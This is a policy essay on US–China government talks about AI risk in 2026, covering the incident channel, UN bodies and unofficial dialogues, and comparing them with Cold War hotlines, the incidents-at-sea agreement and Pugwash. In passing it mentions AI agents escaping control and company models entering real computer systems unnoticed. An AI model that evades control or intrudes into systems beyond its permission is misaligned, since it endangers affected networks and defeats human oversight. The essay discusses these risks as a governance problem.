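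After the Chinese and American presidents met in Washington in September 2026, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said they had agreed to use their talks on AI to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" (Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)). China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese state news site, argued that sharing experience would reduce misjudgements and help both countries deal with sudden dangers. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wants the talks to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that both governments wanted to be sure they could manage a cross-border crisis.

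Fearon's work on bargaining suggests that talks should work better on accidents, terrorists' use of AI and systems that escape control than on who is ahead. Rivals have good reason to doubt what they tell each other about their strength and resolve, but a government gains much less by lying about a danger that both want to avoid. For example, two captains approaching each other in a narrow channel both benefit if each truthfully announces which side he will take, and neither needs proof.

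Talks can help governments prepare for an agreement that inspectors could check, although they do not solve a commitment problem themselves, because they make promises no easier to enforce. For example, two governments that want to limit the most advanced AI systems must first agree on which systems those are. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, expected the first American and Chinese talks to go no further than "basic terms, like what defines a frontier AI model" (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

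### The Geneva meeting of 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest.

The meeting concentrated on military uses of AI, but the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side (Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*).

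China and the United States also wanted different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China treated them partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had treated earlier talks on climate change. The Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks. Holding a meeting can be enough for the first aim, but the second requires people who can answer technical questions.

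Later in 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The Geneva talks lapsed when President Trump took office in January 2025. Someone who had urged the incoming team to continue the talks recalled that the team's view was "far more laissez-faire" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026).

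### The Washington summit

The Trump administration changed its mind because of Mythos, a powerful AI model that Anthropic introduced in the spring of 2026. The model alarmed officials in both Washington and Beijing, who began quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump visited China in May. During the visit, he and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI.

The first took place on the weekend of 19 and 20 September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent led the American side, and the two countries' trade negotiators discussed AI as part of their eighth round of economic consultations (Qin (2026), in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Diplomats and security officials had previously been responsible for talks on AI.

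Both governments published summaries after the summit. The table compares the lines on AI in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese list, published by Xinhua as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
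| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of "SI" | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of "AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Emergency contact | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |

The difference in names matters less than it appears to, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence, a term Trump dislikes. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House announced that both countries had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese government kept to the old one. The Chinese wording is safer, because an official who took "SI incident" to mean superintelligence in the researchers' sense would hardly ever use the channel.

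Both texts describe the dialogue as a place to "exchange views" and give it no power to make decisions. Neither passage on AI includes or excludes military uses. AI is the seventh of eight items in the Chinese list.

The Chinese government addressed military crises separately, adding after the eight items that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Such a memorandum is a confidence-building measure, a step meant to reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) noted that the Chinese statement gave few details.

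This division leaves a gap when an event is both an AI incident and a military crisis, as it would be if an American military system broke into a Chinese network by mistake. Officials would have to know immediately which channel to use, and whoever answered would need the authority to find out what had happened.

### What a warning could prove

Some people have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). How much a warning would help depends on when it arrives.

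Suppose Chinese officials discover that an American AI system has entered one of their networks, and they think there is a 30 per cent chance it was deliberate. If the United States calls it an accident only after China complains, their estimate stays close to 30 per cent, because a deliberate attacker would say the same.

A warning sent before China has noticed anything is more convincing, because a deliberate attacker who sent one would give away its own operation. Suppose that of 1,000 intrusions, 700 are accidents and 300 are deliberate, and that the United States would send an early warning after 60 per cent of the accidents but only 5 per cent of the attacks. China would then receive early warnings for 420 accidents and 15 attacks, so the chance that an intrusion was deliberate, given a warning, would be 15 in 435, or about 3 per cent.

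The channel would also make the absence of a warning evidence that an intrusion was deliberate, which it would not be without the channel. In the same example, 565 of the intrusions bring no early warning, and 285 of those are deliberate. A Chinese official who finds an intrusion without having received a warning should therefore raise the estimated probability that it was deliberate from 30 to about 50 per cent.

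If the United States warned China after 95 per cent of accidents, only 35 of the 700 accidents would go without a warning, instead of 280. But each of those 35 would look more suspicious to China, and so be more dangerous, because the chance that an intrusion without a warning was deliberate would rise to about 89 per cent.

These numbers are invented, but they show why the missing details matter. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes adds that the public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If the two sides have different thresholds for reporting, one will take the other's silence as a sign of guilt when the other simply did not consider the incident serious enough to report.

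Early warning also requires the sender to notice the problem. In 2026, Anthropic, Google and Meta were slow to realise that their models had entered real computer systems. A channel between two finance ministries would not have helped until the companies had found out and told their government.

### The exchange promised for November

It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November 2026 took place. In September, Bessent expected senior officials to meet in Shenzhen in November to discuss topics including AI agents that escape control (Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026)). On 8 October, a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry's spokeswoman told him to ask the department responsible (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*).

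In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Testing is a promising subject because each side can learn how to find dangerous faults without revealing how it built its models. But a government can also use a good test of whether a model can break into networks to measure how well its own cyberweapons work, so neither side is likely to share everything.

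Trump and Xi met on 19 November for about an hour. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI's dangers and keep the technology under human control. This official Chinese account mentions no session of the dialogue and no agreement on military AI. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that AI guardrails were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

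The next day Bessent described a more definite result. He told CNBC that, under the presidents' agreement, people must always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and AI must not act by itself in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The second wording is much narrower than the first. A missile-defence system that fires by itself would break a rule covering any military decision, but probably not one covering only major actions. The second wording would also not cover a series of small automatic responses that gradually became a large battle.

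Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. For now it rests mainly on one American official's description. The understanding would not have prevented the false report about the Chinese ship, since people were involved in that decision throughout. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the understanding in writing.

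### The UN's dialogue and its scientific panel

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to far more countries. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, and it first met in Geneva in July 2026. All member states can take part, along with companies, researchers and campaign groups. They discuss subjects such as safety, human rights and poorer countries' access to AI, and the two chairs summarise the discussion. The meeting cannot make binding rules.

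The Assembly created a scientific panel at the same time. Its 40 members do not represent their governments, and no more than two may share a nationality. Each year they report on what research shows about AI's benefits, risks and effects, without telling governments what to do. The United States opposed the panel, and when the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Brookings saw a widening divide between the United States and China at the AI summits held that summer.

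The Assembly restricted both bodies to non-military uses of AI, so they cannot take up autonomous weapons or AI advice to commanders, which the UN discusses elsewhere. They are better suited to the danger Ma described, because lost jobs and an unfair division of AI's profits are civilian matters. They can also discuss forged images made by civilians, which might mislead a government in a crisis.

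A scientific panel might reduce one source of disagreement, since governments that trust the same evidence are less likely to disagree widely about what AI can do. A precedent is the UN's climate science panel, which published its first report in 1990, two years before governments signed a climate treaty. Yet agreement about the science has not settled which countries should cut their emissions, or by how much. A shared estimate of AI's power would likewise leave open who should hold back, and the panel may not study the military uses that rivals fear most.

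### Unofficial talks

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track 1 and unofficial talks between experts Track 2. Track 2 participants can try out ideas without committing their countries. They cannot decide anything, so their influence depends on whether officials listen.

A dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, which began in 2019, is among the longest-running of these on military AI. Scholars, former officials and retired officers meet to discuss AI in weapons and national security. They have worked on a list of AI terms with agreed meanings in English and Chinese. Shared definitions matter because an agreement to keep humans "in control" would achieve little if in one language the phrase meant that a person must approve each attack, and in the other that a person need only supervise the system.

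The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023, bring together leading computer scientists from China and Western countries. They focus on the dangers of very advanced AI rather than military matters, though the two overlap. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, help people design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own.

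Companies have taken part in such talks too. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian firm Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023. Company staff know more than most diplomats about how their models fail, but they have trade secrets to protect and an interest in avoiding strict rules.

Track 2 talks can keep going when official ones stop, as the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue did after the Geneva channel lapsed. In October 2026 experts at Brookings were again discussing practical steps for the two governments (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). It is hard to tell how much difference such meetings make. Experts had discussed keeping AI away from nuclear weapons well before Biden and Xi made their statement in 2024, but the presidents might have reached the same view without those discussions.

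### Whether talks buy time for a rival

A government may fear that its rival is talking only to gain time. This fear has some basis in history, since Russian planners in 1912 recommended negotiating to lull the enemy while the army prepared. In the bargaining model, delay helps whichever side is becoming stronger. If a state's chance of winning will fall from 70 to 20 per cent within a year, it loses most of its bargaining power by spending that year in talks that restrain only it.

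American leaders have a similar worry. ChinaTechNews reported that when Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. American leaders may also suspect that China will ask for advanced chips in return for cooperation on safety. The commentary by China Economic Net gives some support to that suspicion, since it praises the dialogue but also argues against barriers to technology and trade. Brookings lists American export controls on chips among the issues the two governments must settle for the talks to succeed.

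Advocates can reply that talks do not require anyone to stop developing AI. The dialogue agreed in 2026 includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in data centres abroad. Bessent told CNBC that keeping a human involved in major operations had "nothing to do with competition", and he still wanted American companies to stay ahead.

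So far, then, the talks cannot have gained China much time. The objection would be more serious if the talks led to limits on AI itself, because a country that kept to them could fall behind one that cheated. Employees of leading American AI companies have called for "pacing the frontier", ThePrint reported. Any international version would need a way to detect cheating.

### Whether the talks have enough substance

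Talks that require nothing of either side are safe for both, but they may achieve nothing. The Geneva meeting had no formal follow-up for more than two years, and in November 2026 the rules for using the incident channel were still unclear. Leaders can also hold a summit just for the photographs. Charles Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, dismissed Trump's three-way meeting with Xi and Putin in Shenzhen as a "photo op".

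At that meeting, the three presidents issued a joint declaration repeating that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it. Putin acknowledged that its goals were not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association in Washington, welcomed the statement about nuclear war but told Reuters that "we need much more than rhetoric".

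Samm Sacks of the think tank New America thinks the AI talks will probably have limited results, but she told ThePrint that a channel where both sides could share observations and watch for AI incidents together would still be an important start. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the regular meetings of lower-level officials could make stability "more durable and institutionalized" than friendship between two presidents could.

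The Geneva channel disappeared when a new president arrived, which supports Wang's emphasis on institutions. Trade is more encouraging. The Board of Trade that the two governments set up after their May summit first met, by video, on 13 November. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, says that results on easier subjects such as farm trade could build trust, but that AI and chip controls are harder. Results on tariffs therefore do not show that the same officials can agree about AI.

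### Whether the right people are in the room

The dialogue's lack of a military channel is harder to excuse. Treasury and commerce officials do not command ships or missiles, and the UN's new bodies are not allowed to discuss them. A call between finance ministries would probably have been too slow to help when American forces were about to board the Chinese ship.

There are still some good reasons to begin with civilians. Private companies build most of the leading AI models, so a dangerous accident may start in a company's laboratory rather than an army's. Armed forces are also reluctant to describe their systems to an enemy, and the Geneva meeting, which focused on military AI, achieved little. Once civilian officials have agreed on what counts as an incident, they could later pass that definition on to their generals.

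That reply works only if the military talks follow. The memorandum on crisis communication would bring in officers who could order a ship to turn back, but in September the two armed forces had agreed only to conclude it soon. If the memorandum doesn't cover AI, the officers who could stop a clash might still have no agreed way to report that an AI system had caused it.

Russia is not part of the dialogue between the United States and China, although it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. A three-way dialogue on nuclear risks could include AI topics such as false alarms and attacks on command networks. China may be wary, because it has long refused three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. But discussing false alarms would not require China to give up any warheads.

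## Whether talks and hotlines have prevented wars

The talks between the United States and China on AI are too new to judge by their results, but rival governments have used hotlines, naval agreements and special envoys for more than a century. Game theorists have also worked out when communication should change what rivals do.

### When words change behaviour

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender loses nothing by sending it and nobody can check or enforce it. Two ship captains in a narrow channel can believe such messages because both want to avoid a collision. But when two governments bargain over something they both want, each may gain by bluffing, so they often cannot believe each other.

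Avoiding a war falls between these two cases. Suppose two governments in a crisis can each hold back or attack. If both hold back, each gets 10 points. If only one attacks, it gets 8 and the victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 2. Both prefer peace, and each should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. Yet a promise to hold back proves very little, because a government that planned to attack would make the same promise. It would get 8 instead of 2 if the other side believed it and held back.

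The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about a similar game in 1990. Charness (2000) tested it on students and found that they cooperated far more often when one of them could announce a choice first. Students playing for a few dollars have less reason to be suspicious than governments do, but the result suggests that promises can build some trust even when the theory predicts they will have no effect.

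Crawford and Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that when two sides' interests partly agree, one side can believe the other about the broad facts but not the details. Suppose one country's AI system has damaged another's network, and only the first country knows how serious the fault was on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The second country wants its response to match the seriousness, while the first wants a response 10 points milder. The second country would not believe an exact number, because the first would always understate it.

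The first country can still credibly say "minor" for any fault below 70 and "serious" for any above. The second country will then respond at 35 or 85, the average of each range. For a fault of 70, the first country would like a response of 60, which is 25 points from both 35 and 85, so it gains nothing by misreporting the fault. If it wanted a response at least 25 points milder than the second country did, no message would be believable. A channel for AI incidents might therefore work better with two or three grades of alert than with detailed reports.

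Dialogue should therefore do most to prevent wars that AI might cause through accidents and false information, and less to prevent those it might cause through shifts in power. It should help least when a leader wants a quarrel abroad to distract voters, because he has no misunderstanding to clear up.

### The Washington–Moscow hotline

In 1958, Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, and Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor, proposed a direct link between the American and Soviet leaders. Negotiations stalled until the Cuban missile crisis showed how badly the leaders needed faster communication, and their governments signed an agreement in June 1963. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) reports that the governments chose teleprinters over telephones because a conversation could lead to hasty decisions, angry outbursts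 and mistranslations.

Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* counts 20 messages between 5 and 10 June. Leaders had not used the hotline in the three weeks before the war, when there was still time to prevent it. In those weeks, Egypt moved troops into the Sinai Peninsula and closed the Straits of Tiran, a step Israel considered an act of war. The Soviet government turned down every opportunity to negotiate.

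The most useful exchange came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty. President Johnson sent aircraft to investigate, and Soviet or Egyptian commanders could have mistaken them for the start of an American attack. He used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, what had happened. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

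Two days later Kosygin used the same link to threaten action, "including military", if Israel did not stop fighting. The leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours. Johnson replied calmly that Israel was about to stop, but he also ordered the American fleet closer to Syria, where Soviet ships could see it coming. The fighting ended that day. Both leaders had reason to tell the truth about the Liberty, whereas Kosygin's threat might have been a bluff.

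The governments also took longer to act than the hotline took to carry their messages. On 6 June the Soviet leadership took ten hours to send a message it had already agreed on, and by then American and Soviet diplomats in New York had reached a deadlock. On 10 June a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington had orders to find out informally how the United States would respond if Soviet forces intervened, but his lunch with an American official came too late to affect the leaders' exchange.

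Johnson later told Kosygin that they had managed to ease the situation by using the hotline. Simon and Simon agree only in part, and think the hotline is a poor channel for negotiation. It probably lowered the risk of a clash on 8 June. But historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders ever meant to intervene, so nobody can show that the hotline prevented a war.

### The agreement on incidents at sea

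In the 1960s American and Soviet crews often harassed each other. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several low passes near an American aircraft carrier, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone on the bomber. Soviet spy trawlers cut across the bows of American ships. *Russian Spy Ship Off Delaware Brings Back Cold War Memories* (Winkler, 2017) describes how the captain of the carrier Enterprise steered his 90,000-ton ship straight at one trawler to drive it away.

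An agreement the two governments signed in May 1972 required captains to keep clear of each other's ships and use agreed signals. They could no longer simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights onto another ship's bridge. Each navy could complain through the other's naval attaché, and officers from both navies met every year to review the complaints.

*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that incidents fell by 60 per cent within two years, from 100 to 40 a year. Pedrozo took these figures from another writer, and they do not fit the other counts. A study in 1972 found only 79 cases in six years, or about 13 a year, though Winkler thinks these were a fraction of the total because senior officers never received reports of the rest. A book review, the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, mentions a list of more than 300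 incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972, or about seven a year. These sources must be counting different things. Incidents probably fell substantially, but the 60 per cent figure is not a reliable measure of the fall.

Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were improving in 1972 for other reasons. President Nixon was in Moscow that week to sign the first agreements limiting nuclear weapons. Captains might therefore have behaved better even without naval rules.

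The agreement's record in bad times is therefore more informative. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States complained that Soviet forces had broken the rules eight times around one American ship. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the yearly meeting in Moscow. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the meeting was the place to raise such complaints, and it went ahead, as Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*. At the meeting, the Americans refused the usual lavish entertainment, and the Soviet officers repeatedly said that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

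After the Soviet Union shot down the South Korean airliner in September 1983, its ships obstructed the American and Japanese search for the wreckage. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016), the American commander in the Pacific told the Soviets to "cut it out" if the agreement meant anything, and "they did". In June of that year, the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, had said that Soviet crews stopped certain kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them at the yearly meetings. In return, the Americans had changed how they approached Soviet bombers.

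The yearly meetings were more than empty talk, because a navy that broke its word could expect the same treatment in the following months. The subject was also narrow. Neither navy had to give up a ship or a claim, and neither gained from a collision. In *Mitigating Miscalculation*, Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) similarly find that modest, clearly defined agreements to give notice of missile launches have lasted.

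Narrow rules work less well when crews are ordered to take risks. In 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about whether foreign warships could sail there without permission. Lawfare notes that dangerous encounters with Russian forces increased again as political relations worsened.

American officials have repeatedly rejected calls for a similar agreement with China. Pedrozo, a retired navy lawyer, supported their position, partly because an agreement would cover only the two navies, while most of the Chinese harassment between 2005 and 2009 came from civilian agencies and private boats. In March 2009, for example, two cargo ships tried to snag the cable that an American surveillance ship was towing. He also argued that China's navy was too weak to deserve equal treatment, but that argument is now outdated. China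 and the United States also disagree about whether foreign military ships may gather intelligence near another country's coast.

### Calls that nobody answered

On Sunday 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 landed without permission at a base on the Chinese island of Hainan. Nobody at the Chinese foreign ministry would take calls from the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, until about nine that night. He told The Wire China's *Eleven Days* (2026) that Chinese officials wanted "a pretty good game plan" before they spoke to anyone.

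Meanwhile, local army commanders had taken charge of the crew. The army's rivalry with the central government made it harder to arrange the crew's release, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talks Nearly Out of Control in Early Hours* (2001).

Prueher and the Chinese then spent two days arguing about whose fault the collision was. A visiting American scholar told him that China would never accept the blame, and Prueher persuaded his government to drop the question and simply call the event a collision. China released the crew after 11 days in exchange for a letter saying that the United States was sorry about the pilot's death and about the landing. The delay did not lead to fighting. Prueher thought that China's wish to join the World Trade Organization and host the Olympic Games had helped, as had the fact that he knew President Jiang Zemin personally.

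The American and Chinese armed forces agreed to set up their own hotline in 2008. One side requests a call, and the other has at least 48 hours to respond, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). When Chinese vessels surrounded the American surveillance ship in March 2009, American officials called but the telephone "just rang", and the two sides spoke about 24 hours later. David Sedney, who negotiated the system, said Chinese staff would answer test calls and holiday greetings but put off anything sensitive.

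In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart. A Chinese spokesman blamed the United States for failing to create "a proper atmosphere" for dialogue, according to The Washington Times (2023).

This was a deliberate choice. Chinese leaders suspect the United States wants hotlines so that it can provoke China and then talk its way out of the consequences. If a reliable hotline would encourage American patrols near China's coast, refusing to answer makes some sense, because it makes the patrols riskier. But refusing also means China may be hardest to reach when a call matters most. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in 2026 could have the same weakness.

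### Talks before 1914

In February 1912 Britain sent its war minister, Richard Haldane, to Berlin to look for a way to end the naval race. He spoke German, admired German philosophy and met both the emperor and the chancellor. Germany wanted Britain to promise to stay neutral if Germany became involved in a war. Britain would promise only that it would not attack Germany without provocation or join such an attack. The German navy offered to build some of its new battleships more slowly but would not give up its building programme.

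Better communication could not have closed this gap, because if Britain stayed neutral and Germany defeated France, Britain would later face a much stronger Germany, and no German promise could remove that danger. Britain also could not guarantee that it would stay neutral once a war began. Germany passed its naval bill that spring, and Britain brought battleships home from the Mediterranean.

In December 1912 Haldane told the German ambassador that Britain would not stand aside if Germany attacked France. The warning was true, but Britain gave up nothing by making it. The emperor was furious and called his military chiefs together to discuss war, but Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg still hoped for British neutrality in July 1914.

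Successful talks could also create false confidence in later ones. Ambassadors meeting in London in 1912 and 1913 helped keep the Balkan wars from spreading. When Britain proposed another such conference in July 1914, Germany declined because it had already promised to support Austria-Hungary.

The German emperor and the Russian tsar, who were cousins, exchanged telegrams directly in the last days of the crisis. After receiving one of the emperor's on 29 July, the tsar cancelled general mobilisation, but his ministers and generals persuaded him to order it again the next day. A hotline might have saved a few hours, but the two governments would still have disagreed about Serbia.

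### What the statistics show

Individual cases can support almost any view of diplomacy, so political scientists have also compared many pairs of states. In *The Influence of International Organizations on Militarized Dispute Initiation and Duration*, Shannon, Morey and Boehmke studied pairs from 1950 to 2000. They counted the international organisations that both states in each pair belonged to, and tested whether this number predicted the start and length of militarised disputes, in which a state threatens, displays or uses military force. They allowed for democracy, distance, military strength and whether both states were major powers.

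Shared membership had no statistically significant effect on whether disputes began, but it made them shorter. The share of disputes still going after 100 days was about 5 percentage points lower for pairs with relatively many shared memberships (36) than for pairs with relatively few (17). The difference was 10 points between pairs with 11 and 48 memberships. It was 29 points between pairs with none and pairs with 107, the highest number in the data, but very few pairs differ by that much.

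Next they separated two kinds of organisation. Organisations able to broker and enforce settlements were associated with shorter disputes. Security organisations that collect information about their members did not shorten disputes, but pairs of countries that shared more of them had fewer disputes. The lower number of disputes gives some support to the idea that information prevents conflict, although no pair shared more than three such organisations.

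The 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras shows how enforcement might work. El Salvador invaded Honduras and ignored a deadline for withdrawal set by the Organization of American States, to which both countries belonged. The organisation's foreign ministers then considered sanctions on Salvadoran coffee, and within days El Salvador began to withdraw its troops. No organisation has similar power over the United States or China, and both can veto decisions of the UN Security Council.

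The data also contain few wars, with only 21 beginning between 1950 and 2000, so the results mostly describe smaller disputes. *Sown for peace*, a doctoral thesis, found that regional organisations reduce the chance that a dispute will escalate to war, but Chiba's *Procuring Peace after Prolonging War* links such institutions to longer wars as well as a longer peace afterwards. With so few wars to study, small choices about method can reverse a result.

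### States that talk may already want peace

Friendly states talk more than hostile ones, which can make diplomacy look more effective than it is. Suppose there are 100 friendly pairs of states, each with a 2 per cent chance of a dispute per year, and 100 hostile pairs, each with a 20 per cent chance. Suppose also that talks have no effect, and that 80 of the friendly pairs hold them but only 20 of the hostile ones do. The average chance of a dispute is then 5.6 per cent among pairs that talk and 16.4 per cent among pairs that don't. A researcher who compared these averages without accounting for hostility would wrongly conclude that talks prevent about two thirds of disputes.

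Shannon and colleagues corrected for a different problem: the length of a dispute can be measured only for states that get into one, and those states are unusual. They found that pairs of states that were unusually likely to enter a dispute also tended to end it quickly, perhaps because some states were bluffing and backed down. This correction does not account for why states join the same organisations, so some of the apparent benefit may still come from shared interests.

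Research on mediation can have the opposite bias, because mediators often go to the worst crises, which can make them look harmful. *Agreement without Peace?* (Beardsley, 2008) found that mediation helped states reach agreement but that their conflicts were more likely to return in the long run. An outsider can press two governments into a deal that may fail once the pressure ends or their relative strength changes. Early mediation does seem to shorten disputes, according to Regan and Stam, as cited by Shannon and colleagues.

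The ideal test would vary diplomacy at random, and Malis (2021) came close in *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy*. American ambassadors usually serve for about three years, so when they leave depends mainly on when they arrived and little on relations at the time. Malis found that after a change of ambassador, militarised disputes between the United States and the host country became more likely and American exports fell. This is better evidence that experienced diplomats reduce conflict than a simple comparison would be, but the study covers ordinary embassies, so it is weak evidence about rival great powers on the edge of war.

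Leaders choose when to hold summits, often after their officials have prepared a deal, so a treaty signed at one is weak evidence that the meeting itself mattered. Summits can also go badly. President Kennedy met the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, and their argument over Berlin left both sides more worried. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall two months later.

### Pugwash and the scientists

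The Pugwash Conferences are a famous model for unofficial talks. They began in 1957, when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The movement and one of its founders, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Supporters credit the conferences with helping to bring about the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences.

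One idea can be traced from Pugwash to a head of government. In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at Pugwash recommended using sealed automatic instruments to detect underground nuclear tests, so that fewer foreign inspectors would be needed. That December Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted at least seven, and the two sides never agreed on a number. The 1963 test ban treaty did not cover underground tests. The scientists had found a useful technical option, but they could not settle how much each government would let the other see.

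The missile-defence case is more impressive but harder to prove. American scientists spent years telling Soviet colleagues that defences would lead each side to build more missiles. Kosygin rejected the argument when he met Johnson in June 1967, but his government accepted strict limits on defences five years later. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista (1999) argues that contacts between scientists helped change Soviet policy. But Soviet leaders also had a simpler motive, since their own system worked poorly and the United States was starting to build a better one.

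Soviet participants needed their government's approval to attend. That limited what they could say, but it also gave them access to officials. Chinese AI scientists may be in a similar position. Many American AI scientists work for companies and may have less influence in Washington than a government adviser had in 1962.

### What carries over to AI incidents

In 2001 and 2009, American officials waited between half a day and a day to speak with China. An AI system that breaks into a network could do most of its damage before the two governments talk. The incidents-at-sea agreement is a better model here, because captains follow its rules without calling anyone. For example, two governments could agree that no automated system may retaliate against an intrusion until a person has reviewed it. A hotline would still be useful afterwards, when leaders are deciding whether to escalate.

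Experience with the hotline in 1967 also showed that a fast link helps little if the officials using it are slow. With AI, officials depend on private companies to tell them about accidents. The naval agreement is not a precedent for this problem, because the two navies commanded their own ships. Governments would need to require companies to report serious incidents quickly, including embarrassing ones.

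An even bigger difference is that, after a cyber intrusion, investigators may not know which country's system was responsible, let alone whether anyone intended it. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* records that the two governments disagreed about the cause of that collision, even though both aircraft and the location were known and one crew survived. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) points out that cyber threats to warships did not exist when negotiators wrote the 1972 rules.

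Prueher's decision to set fault aside may be worth copying. A first message about an AI incident could identify the affected systems and explain how to stop the damage, without admitting blame. Setting fault aside would work best once the damage has stopped, since a government that believes it is still under attack will want to know who is behind it.

Governments would also give up more by accepting rules about entering networks than they did by accepting the naval rules. Neither navy lost anything valuable when its pilots stopped staging mock attacks, but American and Chinese intelligence agencies learn a great deal by breaking into each other's networks. They have little reason to stop, and an accidental intrusion by an AI system may look just like their ordinary work.

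## Ethical rules for military AI and their record

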